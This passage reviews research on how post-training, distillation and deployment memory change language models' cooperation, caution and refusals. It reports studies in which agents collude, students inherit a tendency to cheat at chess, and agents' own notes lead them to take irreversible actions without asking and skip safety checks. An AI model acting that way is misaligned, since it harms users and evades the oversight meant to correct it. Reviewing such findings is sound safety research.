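A longer visible record reduced cooperation too. Across all games except the traveler's dilemma, lengthening the record from 2 rounds to 40 lowered the average cooperation rate by 1.2 points in the pretrained models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 after further training. At each later stage, the decline was larger than the pretrained model's in six of the seven families. The 2.8-point difference between SFT and further training may be due to chance.

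### An inherited disposition, or indifference?

Some evidence supports the idea that pretrained models absorb human habits of play. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of pretrained and aligned models predicted more than 10,000 decisions by real people. In games with several rounds, the pretrained models predicted human choices better by nearly ten to one. The aligned models did better on one-shot textbook games and on first rounds. But human play includes retaliation as well as generosity, and a model that predicts people's choices does not necessarily choose generously itself.

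In *CoopShift*'s public goods game, again with 40 rounds visible, the contribution rates for individual families fit the idea of an eroded disposition less well than the averages do.

| Family | Pretrained, least favorable payoff | Pretrained, most favorable | After SFT, most favorable | After further training, most favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.8% | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
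| Tülu | 98.4% | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr | 47.9% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | 37.9% | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo | 4.8% | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron | 12.8% | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

The average fell because three pretrained models had contributed about 99% of the time regardless of the payoff. In the other four families, the mean contribution at the most favorable payoff rose from 30.5% before post-training to 43.9% after SFT and 53.0% after further training.

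A constant 99% does not resemble human play. In the experiments that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses as a standard, people usually begin by contributing about half of what they have and give less as the game goes on. The three models may simply have favored one answer label. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same team as *CoopShift*, used the label A0 for contributing in the public goods game and for the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *CoopShift* kept that order, a model that always answers A0 would look generous in the first game and greedy in the second. SmolLM2's pretrained model fits this description, since it nearly always contributed and its claims averaged about 4 out of 100.

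Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in reverse order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Repeating the *CoopShift* games with the labels swapped would show how much of the pretrained models' cooperation depends on the label.

Pretrained models that react to payoffs make a better test. OLMo's pretrained model volunteered 83.4% of the time when volunteering required a small sacrifice and 30.3% when it required a large one, a steeper fall than any post-trained model showed in that game. It usually joined the assurance project, where joining pays off if enough others join, but it donated only about 2% of the time in the donation game, where donors always give up some of their own payoff. Nemotron's pretrained model behaved similarly. Both seem to have responded to the incentives, and neither donated often enough in the donation game for its giving to fall much.

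The best evidence of a real loss of cooperation comes from the common-resource game. OLMo's pretrained model held back between 43% and 57% of the time, depending on the payoff, but about 12% of the time after SFT. The result differed for Nemotron, whose restraint at the most favorable payoff rose from 22% to 46% with SFT.

Indifference also explains part of the memory result, because a model that always gives the same answer cannot react to a longer record. The behavior of SmolLM2's pretrained model did not change between 2 and 40 rounds. But indifference is not the whole explanation, because the effect of memory also grew with SFT in OLMo and Nemotron, whose pretrained models responded to payoffs.

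#### Single decisions

Further training after SFT raised contributions in the one-shot public goods game by 8.6 points but lowered them by 0.8 points in repeated play. In the volunteer's dilemma, it raised cooperation by 2.7 points in single decisions and lowered it by 7.3 points in repeated play. If post-training had worn down a general willingness to cooperate, cooperation should have fallen in the one-shot games too.

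The step from pretraining to SFT is more important, but Liu and colleagues report its one-shot rates only for Nemotron, which they followed through seven stages. The rates below are averages over the same six games, with slightly different payoffs.

| Nemotron checkpoint | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
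| RL on human preferences | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| RL on following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| RL on code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| RL on software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

SFT lowered one-shot cooperation by 19 points, but later training more than reversed the drop. With 40 rounds visible, the final model cooperated as often as the pretrained one. The last three stages, which rewarded only correct technical work, changed that rate by less than two points in total.

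#### The same past with a different future

In ordinary play, each checkpoint produces its own history, so a change in the model also changes the partners it meets. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same invented records and varied only the instructions about the future. They told the checkpoints either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another.

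In the common-resource game, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in the pretrained models, 14 after SFT and 25 after further training. Post-training made the models more responsive to the situation in the prompt. In the public goods game, the instructions made almost no difference to the pretrained models, and their effects after post-training were small and inconsistent in direction.

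*CoopShift* comes closest to measuring a disposition in its last-round version, where contributing can only lower the player's payoff. The models still contributed 73.7% of the time in the public goods game. That figure combines all three stages of training, so it cannot show whether post-training lowered the rate. A breakdown by stage, with the labels swapped in half the trials, would be a much better test of erosion than the rates from repeated play.

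Current evidence indicates that SFT changed how models respond to payoffs and to other players' behavior, and that it probably reduced cooperation in some model families. The drop in average cooperation is weak evidence that SFT weakened a cooperative disposition learned from human text.

### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

*The Memory Curse* tested seven models, some much larger than those in *CoopShift*, in four games of up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model was shown more past rounds, and in the other ten it stayed at 95% or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it was shown 2 past rounds and 20.6% when it was shown 80. Showing a model no past rounds usually reduced cooperation too, since it then could not reciprocate.

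To test whether the record's length or its content caused the decline, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested. This decline resembles plastic loss, because cooperation returned once the prompt showed mutual cooperation, without any change to the weights. In a long record, one defection stays visible for many rounds, and the other players also see each player's reaction to it.

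In *CoopShift*, post-trained models responded to past play even when doing so could not benefit them. In public goods rounds labeled as the last, SFT models contributed 51.5% of the time when the record of past play was hidden and 35.8% when it was visible. Models with further training contributed 46.6% and 34.6% of the time, respectively. The effect varied widely between model families, and the test did not include pretrained models.

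A small amount of training can make a model much less sensitive to the record of past rounds. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning about future rounds of the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, fine-tuning raised the model's contributions from 50.3% to 99.9%, and its cooperation in the trust game, which was not in the training data, from 34.8% to 100%. They selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned the decision as much as the reasoning. It learned more than a label, because it also moved toward the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative choice has a different label.

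### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, contribute less to a public good than ordinary assistants do. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds under a prompt that gave them no goal. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the shared pool were multiplied by 1.6. In every round, the copies could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

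Four ordinary assistants contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and in one explanation it wrote that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. People in the experiment on which this one was based gave 18.3.

However, these models differ in much more than reasoning, and two of the five reasoning conditions had only one run each. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the opposite pattern, contributing more as its reasoning effort increased across three levels (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens), although the last figure is from a single run.

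Later studies used other games, so they are not direct replications, but some compared the same model with and without written reasoning. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Three assistants with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when asked only for an action. When they reasoned step by step, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and two Qwen models mostly defected, though their results varied between runs.

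That supports the finding about reasoning, but it also shows that the original cooperation was shallow. It depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and broke down when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave the same actions neutral names. Reasoning may have replaced a reaction to a friendly word with a calculation of payoffs.

The results in *The Memory Curse* are less consistent. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the public goods game, though, Gemma-3-12B never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53.0% of the time with it. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79.2% of the time when it saw exactly three past rounds and never at any other history length, which suggests that a difference in the prompt or processing affected some of the data.

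If reasoning makes models follow payoffs more closely, it should reduce cooperation only where defecting earns more than cooperating. Bin Tareaf found a hint of this in a bargaining game that gave players a fixed 40 points for refusing an offer. Of twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold for accepting offers at the point where accepting earned more than refusing.

### Honesty and acceptance of oversight

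These games give players almost no opportunity to lie. Even in the trust game in *CoopShift*, the players who receive the investment decide in advance whether to return money, and the software carries out their decision, so nobody can break a promise. The games also give no player the authority to correct another or shut it down. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the players who punish are equals with their own interests, so tolerating their punishment is different from accepting oversight.

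A model that defects may be doing what the user asked. Liu and colleagues told the models in both studies to maximize their long-run payoff, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Some of the decline after SFT could therefore come from models obeying but misjudging which moves would maximize that payoff. However, in Nemotron, RL on following instructions raised cooperation from 38.7% to 55.9% with 40 rounds visible, which counts against this explanation.

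None of these experiments measured refusal, truthfulness or acceptance of correction, so they cannot show whether a model that becomes less generous in games also becomes less honest or less willing to accept oversight. All 21 checkpoints in *CoopShift* are public. Running them through standard tests of honesty and refusal would show whether the families that lost the most cooperation in games also changed the most on those tests.

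## What passes from teacher to student in distillation

Developers use distillation mainly to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one. They choose the training data with that ability in mind and judge the student by it. If the teacher is also honest or careful about harm, the student can learn those traits only from the teacher's outputs.

### How a student learns from a teacher

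The developer chooses prompts, such as 10,000 mathematics problems. The teacher answers them, and a filter usually removes answers that are wrong or badly formatted. The student, often already a finished assistant, then trains on the rest. In the simplest method, it learns to reproduce the teacher's text, as in any supervised fine-tuning. A second method passes on more information by training the student to match the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for them.

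The choice of distillation method can greatly affect what a student learns about rare behavior. Suppose one teacher would open its answer to a harmless question with "Sorry" once in 1,000 times, and another once in 10,000 times. In 500 written answers, the first teacher has a 61% chance of never opening with the word and the second a 95% chance, so often neither set of answers will show it. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the tenfold difference in every answer.

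With any of these methods, a teacher solving mathematics problems doesn't have to refuse harmful requests or accept corrections, so nothing in the data would obviously pass either behavior on to the student.

### The comparison with a founding population

Biologists call a similar bottleneck the founder effect. When a few animals start a new population, they carry only part of the genetic variation of the population they left. All living Père David's deer descend from 18 animals, which carried 36 copies of each gene. If those 18 were a random sample of a larger herd, a variant that made up 5% of the copies in the herd had a 0.95^36 ≈ 16% chance of being absent among them, and a variant at 1% had a 70% chance.

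In distillation, the omission usually results from the developer's choice of examples rather than from chance. If 1% of an assistant's everyday requests called for a refusal, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. A developer who selects only mathematics problems gets none. Adding more of these problems doesn't help, whereas adding more founders would make an omission less likely.

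Animals that found a new population also carry genes for traits they aren't expressing. Moose that had never met a wolf would still bring the capacity for vigilance to a new island, whereas a student model learns only from what the teacher does. And unlike an empty island, the student usually has dispositions of its own, which the new training may damage.

Attempts to fix this by adding harmful requests to the prompts have had mixed results. In *SafeSteer* (2026), students learned safe behavior from a teacher that refused nearly everything, without copying its refusals of harmless instructions. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on a teacher's mostly safe answers. Students evidently do not always acquire a disposition that their teacher demonstrates.

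### Losing the student's own refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three large assistants into smaller ones from the same families, using general, harmless instructions. Half of the training signal came from the teacher's probabilities and half from reference answers in the dataset. They also varied the chat template, the special markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. They tested every student with the template, as in normal use.

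| Student and test | Harmful-response rate before | Distilled with template | Distilled without template | Fine-tuned with template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
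| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

With the template, distillation made all three students less safe on these tests and on two others. Fine-tuning on the reference answers without a teacher (last column) reduced safety about as much for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests. Most of the loss in those cases was therefore erosion that ordinary fine-tuning also causes, rather than a failure to inherit the teacher's refusals. LLaMA's result on HarmBench is an exception, because the teacher seems to have added to the loss.

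Distilling without the template protected the students much less than the table suggests. When Budathoki and colleagues also tested these students without the template, their harmful-response rates on SORRY-Bench were 13 to 21 points above those of the original models. The increase appeared mainly when the test format matched the training format. A developer who distills without the template and deploys with it may avoid most of the harm, but only while every request uses the template.

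Distillation does not always erode refusal. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained two student assistants on answers that their teachers, which were identical copies of them, had given to harmless prompts. The students' harmful-response rates were 2% and 6%, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. The answers were close to what each student would have written anyway, so the training had little to change. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that models forget less when they train on their own answers.

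### Caution learned from science questions

To detect inheritance, researchers need teachers that differ in a disposition and students that answer the same questions, so that any gap between the students must come from the teachers. Tang and Yen (2026) used this design in *Imprinting*. Using 22 short scenarios, they trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of an operational goal and another to avoid them. Both copies and the original then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly and trained three smaller models from other developers or earlier generations on the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

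The students were tested on decisions such as whether a delivery company should halve its delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
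| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

All three students followed the order of their teachers. The gap between the second and last columns of results ranges from 15 to 28 points, compared with 31 points between the two teachers. The gap persisted when Tang and Yen retrained two students with different random seeds.

Students of the harm-accepting teacher missed most of the extra caution they would have gained from the original teacher, but they did not become clearly more reckless than they had been before distillation, and two became somewhat more cautious. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to accept damage to property, so part of what they learned may have been a general reluctance to take risks.

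Other teachers passed on less. The Granite students avoided harm at almost the same rate whichever version of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B taught them.

In this experiment, refusal did not change in the same way as caution. After distillation from any of the three Qwen teachers, the Qwen student complied with more harmful requests on SORRY-Bench than before, while the Ministral and Granite students complied with fewer. The direction of the change depended on the student, not on the teacher. But the teachers all refused at nearly the same rate, so there was little difference to pass on.

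#### Where the caution was in the answers

Tang and Yen looked for positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These were about 2% of all positions and often involved ordinary words such as "rather" or "outcome". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not noticeably reduce it.

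Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the effect either. The gap was smaller but still present when the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it. A person screening the data for signs of recklessness would probably have found nothing to remove.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can inherit a teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher is told to love owls and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers. A student that starts as the same model trains on these sequences without seeing the instruction, and often comes to name the owl as its favorite animal.

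#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let *J* be a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training minimizes half the squared difference, the first step with learning rate *α* changes the student's weights by

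*αJ*ᵀ*J*Δ.

The dot product of this step with Δ is *α*‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about. The calculation doesn't show which part of Δ the student acquires, so the step may still do little to pass on the owl preference. The argument no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student's outputs then respond differently to changes in each weight.

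*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal states in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes as well as its opinions. The student learns a similar shift in order to reproduce the numbers, and so acquires the opinion too. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference almost completely failed to transfer. The mechanism resembles pleiotropy, because one internal change affects two otherwise unrelated traits. Related traits can also change together, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also came to prefer animals, cities or colors similar to the teacher's favorite.

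#### Testing the limit

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same limit for a skill. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student that started as the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting, while a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as a control.

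Experiments on smaller models show that the limit is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their initial random weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

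| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need a shared starting point, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The largest effects between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities worked more reliably, and passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities for animal names carried much of the signal there, so the data was more closely related to the preference than a list of numbers would be.

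Studies also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. Feng and colleagues agree that training all the weights on a modest amount of data does not transfer the preference, but they found that training on far more data can. When they adjusted the learning rate for each size of LoRA adapter, the smallest adapter produced the strongest transfer, whereas Nief, Fu and colleagues had found that transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes.

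In one comparison, a student trained with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights on the same numbers. This complicates the advice to train gently, because LoRA can protect a model's own refusals during ordinary fine-tuning but may transfer more of a teacher's hidden traits.

### Which dispositions travel

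A disposition that slightly changes many answers leaves more evidence in ordinary data than one that appears only in response to a particular request. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two directly by training some teachers on a science test's questions and others to refuse whenever a prompt contained certain trigger words. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions.

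Knowledge of the test passed to most students. One small Qwen model improved from 50.0% to 57.3%, while a student of a teacher without the special training scored 49.2%. When the trigger was present, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3% of the time, while those trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5% of the time.

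A student can learn a conditional habit from text its teacher wrote if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and reached 17.0% at best.

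This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. An ordinary refusal occurs only in response to a harmful request, so a teacher's mathematics answers contain little information about how it would handle one. Readiness to accept risk, however, may affect word choice in many kinds of reasoning. It can also pass between model families because any model can learn from the meaning of full sentences, whereas the traces in number sequences seem to depend mostly on the quirks of one model.

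A student can still inherit a change in its teacher's refusal behavior when the change is general. König and colleagues also altered their teachers' internal states to make them refuse less, and applied the change while the teachers answered harmless prompts. The harmful-response rate rose to 92% in the most altered Qwen teacher and to 60% in its student. After adjusting for the control student, the student's increase was about 61% of the teacher's. The Llama student's rate stayed at 5% when its teacher's had reached 45%, and rose to 33% only when the teacher's reached 97%. Each student started as the same model as its teacher, which is the most favorable case for this kind of transfer.

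A tendency to cheat passed from teacher to student in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues pushed a Qwen model toward cheating at chess, then trained students to match its probabilities on number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Faults may even pass more readily than good conduct. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) found that small image, audio and text networks often learned little from their teachers, and that when they did learn from them, they copied mistakes more than correct answers. Part of this imbalance is expected, because a student that also learns from the true labels would agree with most of the teacher's correct answers anyway. Results for assistants are more mixed. Distilled models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*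 expressed stereotypes about twice as often as ordinary assistants on harmless prompts (10.5% compared with 4.9%), but in one test that tried to extract private information, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for ordinary assistants.

Repeated distillation could either dilute a trait or build it up. If each student started from the original model and acquired 61% of its teacher's change, about 23% would remain after three rounds. If each student instead started from the previous student's weights, the changes could accumulate. König and colleagues tested only one round.

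### Safety training afterwards

Tang and Yen trained their student models further after distillation. One method, preference optimization, trains a model to favor the safer of two answers. It made the students of both the original and the harm-accepting teacher more cautious. Harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 28.1% to 65.5%, far above its level before distillation.

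The difference between the teachers was still visible in their students. The gap fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points in the Qwen students, a persistence of 0.88, and from 16.6 to 7.0 points in the Granite students, a persistence of 0.42. Training on scenarios similar to the test did no better at closing the gap, with persistence of about 1.03 for Qwen and 0.46 for Granite. A developer could therefore see a large improvement in safety while much of the inherited difference remained.

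Supervised training on answers from a safety dataset lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students and raised their harmful-response rates on HarmBench to at least 60%. The gap between students of different teachers nearly vanished, but only because every student now accepted almost any harm. Tang and Yen had more success when they replaced answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original teacher before distillation, which made the students more cautious without a significant loss of accuracy.

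## Deployment where other conduct pays

A company that deploys a model usually judges it by sales, ratings or finished tasks, and these measures can favor conduct that the model's training discouraged. A customer-service agent, for example, may get its best ratings for granting refunds it should have denied. Such experience can change an agent's behavior in three ways.

| What changes during use | Are the weights the same? | What would undo the change |
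|---|---|---|
| The context, which fills with past decisions and their rewards | Yes | Starting a new session |
| Notes, tools or workflows that the agent writes for itself | Yes | Deleting or restoring them |
| The model, through further training on data from its use | No | Returning to an earlier checkpoint, or more training |

If only the context has changed, a loss of good conduct resembles plastic loss, and clearing the context should restore the old conduct.

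### Does clearing the history restore the old conduct?

When the weights are fixed, logic alone nearly answers the question, because the same input gives the same probabilities whatever happened in an earlier session. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment on agents whose prompt includes a description of themselves. The researchers edited this description, let the agent accumulate 50 items of memory, and then restored the original description. In one run, the agent's answers stayed almost as far from the originals as before the restoration, because the memory was still there. The researchers don't count the condition in which they also cleared the memory as a real test, because the input was then identical to the control's and the drift had to disappear.

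Resetting an agent may not undo its drift unless the reset removes everything that carries the drift. A new session achieves little if the agent reloads its old notes or finds files it changed the day before.

### A history that rewards the deviation

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how a growing history can override training. In round *r*, the model receives the task and its history so far, *H*ᵣ₋₁. It makes a decision, *d*ᵣ, and the environment returns feedback, *R*ᵣ, which describes the outcome and the reward. The software adds both to the history,

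*H*ᵣ = *H*ᵣ₋₁ ∪ {(*d*ᵣ, *R*ᵣ)},

and puts the longer history into the next prompt. The weights never change, so everything the model learns comes from reading its own record.

#### Tool use

In one experiment, a model could solve mathematics problems either by running code or by reasoning alone. It lost 0.7 units for running code and 0.2 for reasoning alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Running code was therefore worth the extra 0.5-unit deduction only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

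Han and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to use a tool. One copy learned through preference optimization, and the other through RL that gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for using the tool. They then showed each copy a few easy problems and tested it on hard ones.

| Tool use on hard problems, by number of easy problems seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
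| Without tool training | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Preference optimization | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| RL | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |

Relative to the model without tool training (the control), persistence after five easy problems is 3.9/14.0 = 0.28 for preference optimization and −7.6/12.1 = −0.63 for RL. The negative value means the RL model used the tool less than the control did. All the percentages fit a test of 157 problems. At that size, the final 7.6-point gap could be due to chance, but the disappearance of the RL model's 12-point lead probably isn't. The researchers never cleared the history midway, but the first column shows what clearing it would restore, since a model whose history has been deleted is in the same position as one with no history.

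The RL model's figures look more like a steady decline that starts immediately than the tipping point Han and colleagues infer, because the largest drop came after a single easy problem and later drops were smaller.

Tool use is a weak stand-in for cooperation, because running code to check arithmetic doesn't involve sacrificing anything for others, being honest or accepting oversight. The environment also rewarded models for skipping the tool on easy problems, which saved half a unit, so the pressure was reversed rather than removed. The models then carried the habit over to hard problems, where skipping the tool probably wasn't worthwhile. On those problems, the RL model's tool use fell by 40 points and its accuracy by 14. If the lost tool use explains the whole fall in accuracy, running code raised the chance of success by about 35 points, far more than the 10 needed to justify using it.

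#### Collusion

In another experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough copies colluded to reach a threshold, each colluder's capital grew by, for example, 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Copies that didn't collude kept what they had. At a threshold of four, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. Preference optimization against collusion lowered this to 57.1%, and RL against collusion lowered it to 35.7%.

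Collusion then rebounded at thresholds of two and four but declined at six and eight, often almost to zero by the last round. The payoffs explain much of this pattern. An agent gains as much when collusion succeeds as it loses when collusion fails, so colluding has a positive average payoff if it succeeds more than half the time. The next table shows how often one colluder would succeed if each of the other seven agents decided independently.

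| How often each of the others colludes | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.7% | 95% | 48% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 57.1% | 99.7% | 87% | 36% | 2% |

At a threshold of four, a group that colludes 35.7% of the time is almost exactly at break-even, so one round in which enough agents happen to collude can lead the rest to join. In a group of RL-trained agents that Han and colleagues traced, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Collusion usually fails at the higher thresholds, so its decline in those cases is weak evidence that the training lasted.

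It is doubtful that this experiment measures a loss of cooperation. The payoffs are those of an assurance game, in which joining normally counts as cooperating, and everyone in the game gains if all eight agents join. In the traced group, the agents described the choice in their reasoning as keeping or sharing information. The experiment shows that a trained preference can give way within three rounds when the rewards oppose it, but that preference was for staying out of a joint venture.

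#### A bargaining test where training held

A third experiment had a different result. Eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number that some were told to raise and others to lower. An agent violated its role if it proposed no change or a change in the wrong direction. Violations increased over the rounds in the untrained Qwen model and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low in a Qwen model trained to keep to its role.

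This counts against the paper's general conclusion that experience quickly erodes alignment. Unlike the collusion experiment, the bargaining game had no fixed bonus for breaking the role. Agents got a better score when the number moved their way, so breaking the role helped only agents who happened to side with the majority. The effects of training may last longer where deviation is rewarded only occasionally, though the two experiments also differed in the game, the training data and the size of the model.

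### Long tasks and borrowed histories

Newer agents are better at keeping to a goal during a long task, but another agent's history can still lead them away from it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly held to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. A company that replaces an agent's model mid-task but keeps the record may therefore get less improvement than it expects.

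The length of a task does not by itself predict when an agent will fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Capable models usually made a profit, but every model fell into a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

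The survey also describes how an agent can lose its restraint without any reward for bad conduct. When a context becomes too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary of what matters for the current task. The summary can leave out a safety rule from the start of the session because the rule has not come up since. Biological traits that organisms rarely need are vulnerable to loss for a similar reason. However, the agent loses an instruction rather than a disposition, and the operator can restate the rule.

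OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also built tests from the failures and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. These measures restored the pressure that maintains cooperative behavior during deployment, so the case doesn't show what the model would have done without that pressure.

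### What agents write for themselves

An agent that keeps notes can carry a change in behavior from one session to the next while its weights stay the same. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared fresh sessions with and without memory from ordinary, harmless interactions. In one example, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness. The agent recorded a general rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. In simulated high-stakes tasks, agents' notes led them to take irreversible actions without asking the user and to skip safety checks. Good conduct can therefore weaken because an agent applies a reasonable request too widely, even when no attacker has planted notes in its memory.

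Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how memory affects refusal. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and summarized the strategies it had found useful. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. Its harmful-response rate rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many answers were neither refusals nor successful harmful code.

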